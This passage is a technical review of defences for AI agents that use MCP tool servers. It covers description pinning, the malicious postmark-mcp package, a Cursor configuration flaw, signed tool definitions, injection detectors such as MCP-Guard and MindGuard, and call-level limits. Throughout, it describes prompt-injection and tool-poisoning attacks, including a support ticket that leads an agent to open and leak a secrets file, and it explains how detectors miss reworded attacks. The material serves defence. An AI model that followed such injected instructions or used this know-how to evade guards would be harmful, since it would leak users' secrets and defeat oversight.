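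If a tool description was poisoned from the start and the user misses it at the first approval, the wrapper stores it as the approved version and passes it to the model each time. OX Security's survey suggests that this may be the more common situation. The review does show the user the full text, but they still have to read every description, on what may be a large server, and recognise the sentence that doesn't belong. Trail of Bits' announcement includes no evidence on how often people succeed.

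### postmark-mcp: new code behind an old description

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an update had made the package postmark-mcp harmful, and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark is an email service whose owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an official MCP server. A developer had copied the official code and published it under the same name on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages.

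Koi counted 15 clean versions. Version 1.0.16, which the developer released on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email the server sent. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates the malicious code to the same version.

Koi's timeline lists no other change in that version. The tools' names, descriptions and arguments would have produced the same hashes, so a pinning wrapper would have kept relaying calls. Checking the calls would not have revealed the blind copy either. The model supplied the right recipient, and the server added the blind copy afterwards, in a request to Postmark that does not travel over MCP. The host then received an ordinary message saying that the email had been sent.

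The scale of the damage is less certain than the mechanism. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But Paubox, which sells secure email, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, and one organisation can account for many downloads. Koi, which sells a product for detecting such packages, calls its own figures a guess. It also warns of tools that work normally for months before becoming malicious. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer had uploaded this package only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, few users had time to build much trust in it.

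A user can guard against this kind of update by fixing the program's version as well as its descriptions. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, notes that a local server's owner can fix the version and also store a hash of the program file. Someone who had fixed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line by accident, but they would eventually want to upgrade. With the version number in the launch command, mcp-context-protector would treat 1.0.16 as a new server and prompt the user for a full review. That review would display the same harmless descriptions as before, so somebody would have to read the code to find the problem.

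Even that is impossible for a remote server, because the program runs on the operator's machines. Totten, writing for the gateway vendor Zuplo, adds that its gateway does not yet pin tool descriptions automatically.

### When an attacker edits the host's configuration file

Pinning works only while the host's configuration file starts the wrapper. An attacker who can change that file can replace the wrapper.

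Cursor had a flaw that made such a change easy to hide. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found it for the security company Check Point and described it in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor reads MCP configuration files from a project's folder, which programmers often share through a common repository. It asked the user to approve each new server entry, but tied the approval only to the entry's name. An attacker who could write to the repository could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then put a different command under the same name. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again each time the colleague opened the project.

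Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. In the researchers' tests, the new version asked for approval after any change to an entry, even an added space. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* gives it 8.8, both of which count as high. Tenable, another security company, found that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

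This is a rug pull on the launch command, and Cursor fixed it with pinning by the host. A wrapper could not have prevented the attack, because it never starts if the attacker's command replaces it. If the attacker keeps the wrapper and changes only the server command that follows it, mcp-context-protector will detect a new server and withhold its tools, but only after running the command. The host therefore has to ask the user about a changed entry before it runs anything. Users can reduce the risk by reviewing every change to these files as they would review code.

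### Alert fatigue

An exact comparison produces an alert for every change, and nearly all changes to honest servers are harmless. Trail of Bits raises this objection to its own wrapper. A company whose MCP server gives access to a large and complex service may update the tool descriptions each time the service changes. Users who have to review changes this often will start to approve them without reading, or will remove the wrapper.

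The design reduces this problem somewhat because the wrapper withholds only the altered tool, so a busy user can keep working with the others and review the change later. Users can also easily overlook a tool that disappears without a message, as the weather example shows. A change to the instructions, however, interrupts everything, which gives a user in the middle of a task a strong reason to approve quickly.

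Trail of Bits recommends that organisations with frequently changing servers have security engineers review the changes centrally. Suppose 200 employees use the same ten servers, and each server changes twice a month. If employees reviewed the changes individually, they would make 4,000 decisions a month, most of them by people with no training in spotting an attack. A central team would make 20. These numbers are hypothetical, and Trail of Bits gives no figures for how often real servers change. With central review, employees have to wait for the team, and one mistaken approval affects all of them.

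The recommendation also acknowledges that the wrapper's own review step suits individuals better than large organisations. The wrapper stores approvals on each user's machine. Trail of Bits' README lists an option to use a different approvals file, so a team could in principle prepare and distribute one. This should work for remote servers, because everyone uses the same address. Local servers are harder because the wrapper identifies them by their exact launch command, which usually contains folder names that differ between computers.

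Another pinning tool, *mcpseal*, writes its hashes to a file that programmers store in the project's repository, according to its PyPI page. Colleagues can then discuss a changed tool as they would a code change. A hash shows only that the text is different, so they still have to fetch the old and new wording to judge the change.

Central control does not necessarily include pinning. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* explains how an administrator can allow or block tools for others by name. The "Allow all tools" setting also allows any tool the server adds later. A list of permitted names would block added tools, but it would still allow a permitted tool whose description had been rewritten. Cursor's flaw also came from relying on a name.

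### Signed tool definitions

Pinning establishes that a text has not changed since the user approved it, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that would use digital signatures to identify the writer.

Under the proposal, a company that offers tools holds a private key and makes the matching public key available to hosts. The company writes a definition for each tool, with its name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and signs the whole definition with its private key. The host's client checks the signature with the public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool or warn the user.

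The client then compares the definition with the last one the user approved. If the version number is higher, the client asks for approval again. If the version number is the same but the content is different, the client records tampering and also asks again. If the version is older than the approved one, the client follows the policy its makers set.

A valid signature proves that someone with the company's private key signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against impersonation, which Bhatt and colleagues call "tool poisoning". In their example, an attacker copies the name and description of a trusted document scanner, and the user cannot tell the copy from the original. A signature could also have exposed postmark-mcp as an imitation if ActiveCampaign had signed its official tools and the host had checked for ActiveCampaign's key. Without that check, the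 developer could have signed the copy with his own key, and the signature would have been valid.

A signature does not prove that the definition is harmless. A dishonest company can sign a poisoned description, and so can a thief who has stolen an honest company's key. A signature also does not prove anything about the program that runs when the model calls the tool. Bhatt and colleagues try to reduce this second problem by letting the definition include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool. If the service's interface changes, the hash changes too, and the company has to issue a new version for the user to approve.

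That works when an honest company changes its interface. But the company calculates the hash itself, and the hash covers only the description of the interface, not the code. The line that added a blind copy in postmark-mcp would not have changed that description. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with the same problem, in which the operator of a wallpaper tool secretly alters it to search the user's documents but keeps the same version number. If the signed definition also stays the same, the client has no change to detect.

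One variant of ETDI uses OAuth, a widespread standard for granting access. Unlike local pinning, this variant has a separate identity provider that vouches for each tool and can withdraw its backing if the tool proves malicious. A user of mcp-context-protector who has approved a bad server has to learn of the problem some other way.

Bhatt and colleagues' scheme needs many parties to take part. Companies must look after their keys, and the makers of hosts must build in the checks, whereas Trail of Bits' wrapper works with existing software. Trail of Bits claims similar guarantees for its wrapper, which is fair for later changes to a tool's text, but the wrapper cannot establish who is behind a server. Bhatt and colleagues have published a trial implementation but no measurements of attacks stopped or time added. Their scheme would not relieve alert fatigue, since the user has to approve every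 new version, and they list the design of those approval requests among the problems still to solve.

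## How well can a wrapper recognise injected instructions?

Pinning does not help against an attack in a description that the user has already approved, or in a tool result. A wrapper needs a guardrail against these attacks. Developers build guardrails from fixed patterns, trained classifiers or a second language model acting as a judge, and some combine all three.

### Patterns, classifiers and judges

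A pattern detector searches for character sequences that its developer specified in advance, such as the usual path of a private SSH key or the word "ignore" followed by "previous". The search typically takes a few milliseconds at most and gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can easily see what raised an alarm. But because the detector matches only wording, it misses the same request in different words and flags a harmless security manual that quotes the phrase.

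A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless texts. For each new text it outputs the probability of an attack, and the guard raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A classifier can catch wording that nobody wrote a pattern for, as long as the text resembles the attacks in its training data. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. The output is only a number, so a reviewer doesn't learn the reason for an alarm.

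A judge is a general-purpose language model that is asked whether the text is safe. It can use general knowledge to conclude, for example, that a tool for adding numbers doesn't need an SSH key, even if the request for the key uses unfamiliar wording. A judge is usually slower than the other methods, and its answer can vary between runs. Like the agent it protects, it cannot reliably tell data from instructions, so an attack can influence its verdict.

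Inside a wrapper, none of these methods have access to the user's conversation. For example, a tool result might contain an email with the sentence "Please forward the invoice to the accountant." Forwarding the invoice is part of the job if the user asked the agent to deal with the requests in that email, but if the user only asked for a summary, an agent that forwards it has followed an injected instruction. The text is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the text cannot distinguish them.

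### A scanner test with 45 attacks and 125 harmless descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli measured how often poisoned text fools agents. They also tested a pattern scanner that reads tool descriptions when a server registers its tools. It flags a description that contains a command followed by a tool name or web address, appears to contain encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters.

They ran the scanner on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's official one. It rejected a scenario if it flagged any of the scenario's descriptions.

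| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| Length over 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of these | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The encoding and length checks caught nothing that the instruction check missed. Without them, the scanner would have rejected the same 20 scenarios and flagged six harmless descriptions instead of nine.

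Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server. One included the advice to use `read_text_file` instead. This advice is useful, but many attacks also tell the model to use another tool, so a pattern can match both. A wrapper has its server's full tool list, so it could ignore references to those tools. This would probably remove most of these false alarms, but it would also let through some attacks that misuse the server's own tools. Shaikh and Montaruli do not report testing such a rule.

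Some of the 25 missed scenarios placed the attack outside the description, for example in a tool result, and this scanner checks only descriptions. Others used wording that the patterns did not cover. Shaikh and Montaruli consider description scanning a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder, and recommend combining it with pinning and with checks on results.

### Why most alarms would be false

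The effect of a 7.2% false-positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company scans 1,000 tool descriptions, of which 10 are poisoned. At a detection rate of 44.4%, the scanner catches about 4 of the 10. It also flags about 71 of the 990 harmless descriptions, so only about 6% of its alarms are real.

The general formula, with *p* for the poisoned share of all descriptions, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

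share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how common poisoned descriptions are, so the 10 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The result changes a great deal with this number:

| Poisoned descriptions per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4 | 72 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 71 | 6% |
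| 100 | 44 | 65 | 41% |

The calculation treats each scenario as one poisoned description, but the 45 scenarios contain 95 descriptions, and some scenarios place the attack outside the descriptions. The detection rate for poisoned descriptions alone could therefore be higher than 44.4%. The conclusion would change little, since even a scanner that caught all 10 poisoned descriptions would raise about 71 false alarms, and only 12% of its alarms would be real.

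The false-positive rate matters more, but 125 descriptions are a small sample for estimating it. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 13%, or roughly 33 to 131 false alarms in the example.

A security team could still review 76 alarms once, before it allows the servers. But if it read only the flagged descriptions, it would miss more than half of the poisoned ones. Checking tool results is a heavier burden, because results arrive all day and each false alarm interrupts somebody's task.

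### MCP-Guard: all three methods in sequence

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy for MCP traffic that applies the fastest method first, so that less traffic reaches the slower ones.

The first stage has seven pattern detectors. They look for database commands, shell commands, paths to sensitive files, wording typical of faked tool calls, references to outside servers not on an approved list, an "IMPORTANT" tag that can mark hidden instructions, and words and phrases listed as risky. If a detector finds a serious problem, the guard rejects the text and skips the later stages. Operators can update the patterns while the guard is running.

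Text that passes goes to a classifier built on E5, a multilingual embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Xing and colleagues trained the whole model further on labelled attacks and harmless tool descriptions. For each training text, the model outputs a probability *p* that the text is an attack. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the text is an attack and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. For an attack, the penalty is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised most.

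This extra training raised the share of test items that the model classified correctly from 65.37% to 96.01%. The earlier score was little better than the 59% that a detector would get by calling everything harmless.

In the last stage, a language model classes the text as "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". An answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is final. If the model is unsure, the guard rejects the text when the classifier's probability exceeds a threshold, for which the paper gives 0.45 as an example.

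### What each stage caught

Xing and colleagues used 80% of their 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions for training and 20% for testing. Their published percentages fit a test set of 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions, which gives the counts below. For comparison, the table includes GPT-4o-mini alone as a judge and Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which they ran with the same model.

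| Guard | Attacks caught (of 432) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 621) | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patterns | 168 (38.9%) | 4 (0.6%) | 1.8 ms |
| Classifier | 404 (93.5%) | 14 (2.3%) | 55.1 ms |
| Patterns and classifier | 406 (94.0%) | 17 (2.7%) | 49.1 ms |
| All stages, with Llama 3 8B as judge | 427 (98.8%) | 36 (5.8%) | 91.5 ms |
| All stages, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 430 (99.5%) | 40 (6.4%) | 505.9 ms |
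| GPT-4o-mini alone | 419 (97.0%) | 36 (5.8%) | 788.4 ms |
| mcp-scan | 370 (85.6%) | 1 (0.2%) | 613.2 ms |

The patterns add little to the classifier's detection rate, but they save some time because text they reject never reaches the classifier. Their measured detection rate also depends heavily on the test set. Xing and colleagues first tested six of the pattern detectors separately, each on the kind of attack it was meant for, and the detectors caught 98.6% on average. The whole pattern stage caught only 38.9% of the attacks in the full mixture.

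Part of the gap arose because Xing and colleagues narrowed the patterns after the first set of keywords flagged too many harmless descriptions. They reasoned that the later stages can catch an attack the patterns miss but cannot reverse the rejection of a harmless text. The paper gives no separate result for the seventh detector, which looks for prompt injection and is the most relevant to tool poisoning.

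Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner and Xing and colleagues' pattern stage each missed more than half of the attacks they were tested on, though the attacks were different. Their false-positive rates were 7.2% and 0.6%, respectively. Xing and colleagues' tuning probably explains some of the gap. Their paper mentions only training and test data, so they may have tuned the pattern stage on the same descriptions they tested it on, in which case 0.6% would understate its false-positive rate.

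### The judge catches more and flags more

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full guard missed 2 attacks, while the patterns and classifier missed 26 without the judge. But the full guard also flagged 40 harmless descriptions, up from 17. These results contradict the claim in the 2025 paper's abstract that the judge makes the final decision "while minimizing false positives". The claim no longer appears in the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Xing, Qi and colleagues' *MCP-Guard* (2026).

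Xing and colleagues tried eight judges. With each, the guard caught more attacks and raised more false alarms than the first two stages did alone, so the judges mostly added alarms and seldom cancelled any. The guard raised the most false alarms with Llama 2 13B, flagging 259 of the 621 harmless descriptions (42%). All eight are old models by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

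Accuracy, the share of all items that a guard classifies correctly, does not show this trade-off. The classifier alone and the full guard with GPT-4o-mini both score 96.01%, with 42 mistakes each on the 1,053 test items. The classifier missed 28 attacks and raised 14 false alarms, while the full guard missed 2 attacks and raised 40 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and on who has to handle the alarms.

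Attacks made up 41% of the test set, far more than a normal user is likely to see. If 10 in 1,000 descriptions were poisoned, the full guard would catch nearly all 10 and raise about 64 false alarms, so about 13% of its alarms would be real. With the classifier alone, about 30% would be real. With mcp-scan, 84% would be real, but that estimate is based on a single false alarm in the test. Its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and then only about half of its alarms would be real.

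### How far the MCP-Guard results apply

Xing and colleagues say their full collection, MCP-AttackBench, has more than 70,000 samples. About 97% are jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), which the researchers generated by combining templates with instructions written by GPT-4. Of the remaining 2,276 samples, 647 are database or shell commands from public lists. These commands can do damage, but they pose a different problem from a plain English sentence that misleads an agent.

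The training and test items came from the same collection. Xing and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but a classifier can still benefit from training on other items from the same source. The test therefore shows that the classifier recognises new examples of familiar attacks, but not how it would handle unfamiliar kinds. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular detector do much better than fixed test sets suggest.

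All the harmless items in the test were tool descriptions, which are mostly short and similar in style. Tool results can be web pages, emails, program code or bug reports, and some of these contain legitimate commands. The guard's false-positive rate on tool results could be quite different, and it can't be estimated from this test.

### What happens to a flagged result

Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector leaves the choice of guardrail to the user. According to Trail of Bits, it supports LlamaFirewall, an open toolkit from Meta, which the user switches on by adding an option to the launch command:

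```
mcp-context-protector.sh --command "/path/to/server" --guardrail-provider LlamaFirewall
```

Developers can connect other guardrails by writing a small adapter.

Suppose the user in the GitHub case had put the wrapper in front of the GitHub server. When the server returns the list of issues, including the planted one, the wrapper sends the result to the guardrail before the host receives anything. If the guardrail finds no attack, the wrapper relays the result to the host.

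If the guardrail raises an alarm, the wrapper saves the result in a quarantine file in the user's home folder. The host receives an error message that includes the guardrail's output, and the model can tell the user that the wrapper has withheld the issues. A developer who connects a new guardrail should make sure its output doesn't quote the suspicious passage, since that output goes straight into the model's context.

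The user then opens a terminal and runs the wrapper with `--review-quarantine`, which displays the tool call and the full result. If the alarm was false, the user approves the result. The model can then call the wrapper's `quarantine_release` tool to fetch the original text and continue the task.

The model cannot approve the result itself, just as it cannot approve a new server. But if the user overlooks the planted sentence and approves the result, the attack reaches the model. Trail of Bits' documentation also describes no way to release part of a result, so one malicious issue in a list keeps the agent from reading the others.

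The quarantine withholds only the text of a result, because the server has already carried out the call. This makes no difference when the agent is reading issues. But if the call sent an email or created a file, the quarantine does not undo it, and an agent that takes the error message to mean the call failed may repeat the call.

An unattended agent has to stop or continue without a flagged result until somebody reviews it. In an office where people read many emails through such a wrapper, a false-positive rate of a few percent would mean that somebody often has to go to the terminal to review harmless emails. This would cause the same alert fatigue as frequent configuration changes.

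### Making terminal codes visible

The terminal codes that Trail of Bits used to hide text all begin with the escape character, which a terminal does not display. The wrapper replaces this character with the three letters `ESC`.

For example, a weather server might colour its warnings red. The terminal would normally show the words "Storm warning" in red. With the replacement, it shows this:

```
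ESC[31mStorm warningESC[0m
```

The terminal no longer recognises a command, so it prints everything as ordinary text. If a code would have hidden a sentence from the user, that sentence now appears on the screen beside the remains of the code.

Trail of Bits chose to replace the character instead of deleting the codes. Deletion would also reveal the hidden words, but it would leave no sign that anyone had tried to hide them. The remains of a code are a useful warning, since tool descriptions rarely need colours or cursor movements.

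The replacement is automatic during a configuration review, but for live traffic the user has to switch it on with `--visualize-ansi-codes`. It also clutters harmless coloured output, as in the storm warning. The option doesn't reveal text hidden by other means, such as invisible Unicode characters. It helps only if a person reads the output, because it doesn't stop the model from following a sentence that has become visible.

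### MindGuard: tracing a call inside the model

The methods described so far all examine text. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines which parts of the context a model used when it wrote a tool call. Its lead researcher, Zhiqiang Wang, also led the MCPTox study.

The method uses *attention*, a mechanism inside language models. As a model produces each word or part of a word, it assigns weights to the earlier parts of the text, and these weights control how much information it takes from each part. MindGuard adds up the weights for the user's request, each tool's description and each earlier tool result. It does this once for the tool name in the call and once for the arguments, because an attack may change either.

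Raw attention weights are noisy. Some words receive a lot of attention almost regardless of their meaning, so MindGuard filters these out. It then squares the remaining weights before adding them, which reduces the effect of many tiny values. A hundred weights of 0.01 add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.01, while a single weight of 0.5 still contributes 0.25.

For each tool that the model did not call, MindGuard then calculates a ratio:

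influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

MindGuard divides an uncalled tool's influence on a call by the combined influence of the user's request and the called tool. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks an agent to send an email while an unrelated tool for adding numbers is also available. In a normal call, the request might have an influence of 0.5, the email tool 0.4 and the adding tool 0.09, which gives a ratio of 0.1. If the adding tool's description contains an instruction to change the recipient, the values might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

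This could expose the shadowing attack on Cursor, because the malicious tool's description should have had an unusually strong influence on the recipient's address.

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, running two of them both with and without reasoning mode. They used attacks from MCPTox that had succeeded against these models. Their main measure was average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are real as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It ranged from 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from contexts without a poisoned description, and from about 82% to 98% when they came from contexts where the model had ignored one. When MindGuard correctly detected an attack, it identified the right tool in at least 95% of cases.

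These percentages also depend on how common attacks are in the test. For the model Phi-4, 676 of the 1,096 calls in the easier test were poisoned, so a detector that guessed at random would get an average precision of about 62%. The percentages do not measure what share of MindGuard's alarms would be real in everyday use.

MindGuard also covers fewer attacks than a text guardrail could. It uses the ratio to check only tool descriptions, so it would not flag the planted issue in the GitHub case, which arrived in a tool result. Wang and colleagues also leave out calls to the malicious server's own tools, because they expect ordinary permission checks to handle those. The ratio is also based on the assumption that a call should depend only on the user's request and the called tool's own description. Honest descriptions that send the model to a sibling tool do not fit this assumption well, and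 such descriptions caused most of the false alarms in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner.

A wrapper cannot use this method when the host reaches the model through a provider's programming interface (API), because the API returns the model's text and tool calls but not its attention weights. An MCP wrapper has even less access, since it communicates only with the host and the server. Wang and colleagues intend MindGuard for companies that protect their own models and organisations that run open models themselves.

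## Can a wrapper limit what a deceived agent does?

Text detectors miss some attacks, so a wrapper also needs controls on tool calls that still work after the model has followed a hostile instruction. The wrapper receives each call before the server does and can refuse to relay it, regardless of what text led the model to make it.

### A ticket that asks for a secrets file

Khan (2026), in *Securing Model Context Protocol Servers*, describes demonstrating a support assistant he had built, which could search a set of documents and open one by name. A colleague posing as a customer pasted in a ticket with an instruction to open an environment file outside the documents folder. Developers often keep passwords and keys in such files. The agent opened it and began printing it into the chat in front of eight people, even though both tools had worked as designed.

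In Khan's case, the file went no further than the chat. Suppose a similar agent can also send email, and a user asks it to summarise a ticket. The ticket contains an instruction to email the secrets file to an outside address. Without controls, the agent fetches the ticket with `get_ticket`, opens the file with `read_doc`, emails the contents with `send_email` and gives the user a normal summary.

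Now suppose that all three tools come from one server and that the company has put a wrapper in front of it with these rules, in an invented notation:

```yaml
agent: support-bot
allowed_tools: [get_ticket, read_doc, send_email]
rules:
  read_doc.path: inside /support/docs
  send_email.to: staff or registered customers
```

The wrapper relays the call to `get_ticket`. It blocks the call to `read_doc` because the file is outside the permitted folder, and the model receives an error. The secrets never enter the context, so the agent cannot send them. Without the path rule, the recipient rule would still block the email, but by then the agent would have read the file and could have printed it in the chat, as Khan's agent did.

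Trail of Bits doesn't list such rules among mcp-context-protector's features, but it encourages developers to add their own controls, such as checks that stop confidential data from leaving. Khan used MCP-Bastion, which adds its checks to the server program itself, but a wrapper could apply the same rules to the same messages.

### Tools, arguments and destinations

An allowlist lists what an agent may use and blocks everything else. An agent doesn't need `send_email` to summarise tickets, so the strictest allowlist for that task would leave it out. Often a company can't be that strict, because the same agent needs the tool to answer customers at other times.

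Khan describes a related problem, in which a support bot, an analytics job and an administrator's assistant share one server that cannot tell them apart. His solution gives each agent its own access token and list of tools. The support bot can then look up a ticket's status but cannot delete users or issue refunds, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so.

Rules for arguments are harder to write. Khan's configuration rejects any `path` argument that steps up to a parent folder. Allowing only a named folder is safer than blocking one suspicious pattern, because different paths can lead to the same file. But the wrapper then has to work out which file a path leads to, and it may get this wrong if the server runs on another machine or interprets paths differently, so the server should repeat the check just before it opens the file.

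A cap on the number of calls limits damage without evaluating each call. When Khan set the cap to three calls per session, the guard blocked the fourth and fifth. He mentions an analytics agent that kept repeating a paid search over a weekend and ran up a four-figure bill. He tested a handful of single calls, which is enough to show that the rules work as written but not to estimate what share of attacks they would stop.

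A wrapper can check a web address or an email recipient in a call's arguments, but not the connections that a server opens by itself, such as the one postmark-mcp used for its blind copies. The operating system or a container has to limit those connections. A container gives a program its own file system and restricts its access to everything else. Docker's *MCP Security* recommends containers with limits on network access and resources, along with an allowlist of tools and a central log of calls. Docker makes container software, but its advice is sound for the ticket example, because `read_doc` can't open a secrets file that isn't in the container, even if the path rule fails.

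### Credentials and approval

Narrow credentials also limit a deceived agent. Khan partly blames the leak in the GitHub case on an access token that was far too broad. If the token had covered only the public repository, GitHub would have refused to show the agent the private ones. GitHub enforces this limit itself, so the limit holds even if the attack gets past the model, the host and the wrapper. But a user who sometimes needs the agent to work on private repositories has to switch tokens, and may end up using the broad one all the time.

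A guard can also hold a risky call until a person approves it. *MCP-DPT*, a review of MCP defences (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), lists approval steps among the functions of MCP Guardian, an enterprise gateway from eqtylab. In the ticket example, a user who had asked for a summary would probably be suspicious if asked to approve an email. For approval to work, the request must show the full recipient and message, which Cursor's dialog in the WhatsApp case did not. Requests must also be rare enough that people still read them.

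### When every rule passes

Suppose a different ticket contains an instruction to email the customer the full text of an internal troubleshooting guide that includes a service password. The guide is in the support folder, and the attacker is a registered customer. The user has again asked only for a summary.

| Check | Ticket asks for the secrets file | Ticket asks for the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Are the tools permitted? | Yes | Yes |
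| Is the document in the permitted folder? | No | Yes |
| Is the recipient permitted? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | The wrapper blocks the first harmful call | The password reaches the attacker |

The company should move the password out of the guide, but it can't anticipate every document that would be harmful if leaked. It could also filter outgoing text. Khan's guard replaces names, email addresses and card numbers in tool results with placeholders. This works best for information with a recognisable form, and a password in the middle of a sentence may look like any other word.

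Tightening the recipient rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from answering customers. Calling `read_doc` and then `send_email` would have been correct if the user had asked the agent to send the customer instructions from a guide.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, measured a similar gap in rules about destinations. They used a language model to generate 91 versions of a note-reading tool with hidden code that leaks data. A list of permitted network destinations stopped all 71 versions that sent data to an attacker's own server and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. The overall rate of 78% depends on how many of each kind the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate how many real attacks such a list would stop. The attacks came from malicious server code rather than a deceived model, but the rule fails in both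 cases because it restricts where data goes and not which data is sent.

### The wrapper does not have the conversation

To block the email with the guide, a guard would need access to the user's request, which was only for a summary. As Trail of Bits acknowledges, its wrapper lacks this access because the conversation stays in the host, and better rules would not provide it.

The wrapper in the ticket example is fairly well placed, because one server provides all the tools and the wrapper handles both the reading and the sending. If the document and email tools came from separate servers, each with its own wrapper, neither wrapper would handle both steps. A gateway in front of both servers would, but it would still not have the user's request.

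A developer could get around this by adding an argument to every tool and having the model copy the conversation into it. Trail of Bits has shown that malicious servers can obtain conversations through the model, and it advises against building a security control on the same weakness. The method would also rely on a possibly deceived model to report accurately what the user wanted. Trail of Bits recommends building the guard into the application if it needs to check the whole conversation.

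### AlignmentCheck and MCIP-Guardian

AlignmentCheck, a component of Meta's LlamaFirewall, is a guard of this kind. According to Trail of Bits, it uses a model to check a task's entire message history for signs that the agent has departed from the user's stated objectives. If it finds any, the application can stop the task. In the example with the guide, the history would show a request for a summary followed by an email the user didn't request. The wrapper mcp-context-protector cannot use AlignmentCheck because it doesn't have the message history to pass on.

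Even with the history, the checking model can't always tell whether an action serves the user's request. If the user writes "deal with this ticket", the ticket partly defines the job, and emailing the guide may look like a reasonable step. The history also includes the hostile ticket, which could mislead the checking model too. Trail of Bits gives no figures for how often AlignmentCheck catches an attack or stops a legitimate task.

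MCIP-Guardian assesses whether a flow of information is appropriate in its context. As Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe it, the guard records each interaction in terms of a sender, a receiver, the person or thing the information is about, the type of information and the principle under which it moves. A model trained on a catalogue of unsafe behaviour then judges the call in the light of the whole interaction. For the support agent, the records might look like this:

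| Element | Normal reply | Reply with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Support agent | Support agent |
| Receiver | Customer | Customer |
| Subject of the information | The customer's ticket | The company's systems |
| Type of information | Status update | Service password |
| Principle | Customers may learn about their own tickets | Passwords stay inside the company |

The sender and receiver are the same in both columns, so a rule about recipients treats the two replies the same way. MCIP-Guardian could distinguish them if its model detects the password and has information about the company's norms.

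AlignmentCheck and MCIP-Guardian should therefore catch somewhat different mistakes. If a careless user tells the agent to email the guide to a customer, the agent is following the user's goal, but the information flow is still inappropriate. If a hostile ticket makes the agent close other customers' tickets, the agent has departed from the user's goal, though it may not have disclosed anything.

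Rostamzadeh and colleagues' review assesses MCIP-Guardian by its design. They count a defence as covering a class of attack if it is positioned to detect, block or limit that class. By this standard, MCIP-Guardian covers tool poisoning, unauthorised use of resources and tools that collect more information than they need. They report no detection rates or false alarms, so the review can't establish how well the guard performs in use.

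### Blocking calls that depend on untrusted text

With provenance tracking, the guard records where each piece of text came from and blocks sensitive calls that depend on an untrusted source, so it doesn't have to judge a call's purpose.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Agentic AI Defense* to defend against instructions hidden in images, such as the logo in an email signature. A text scanner finds nothing in the logo, but when a tool extracts text or hidden data from it, the instruction enters the agent's context and looks like any other tool result.

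The system, which its developers call decode-time provenance binding, needs two lists from the developer. One names the *decode tools*, which turn images or encoded data into readable text. The other names the *critical tools*, such as those that send email or export secrets. Each result and each critical call then goes through these steps:

1. When a tool returns a result, the layer that relays MCP traffic creates a record with the text, the tool's name, the earlier results it depended on and a trust label. The label is "untrusted" if the tool is a decode tool or if any earlier result it used was untrusted.
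2. The layer signs the record with a secret key. An agent that changes the label cannot produce a matching signature.
3. If the label is "untrusted", the layer notes in its own ledger that untrusted text has entered this agent's context.
4. When the agent requests a critical tool, the layer traces the arguments back through the records and checks the ledger. It blocks the call if it finds an untrusted source or an invalid signature.

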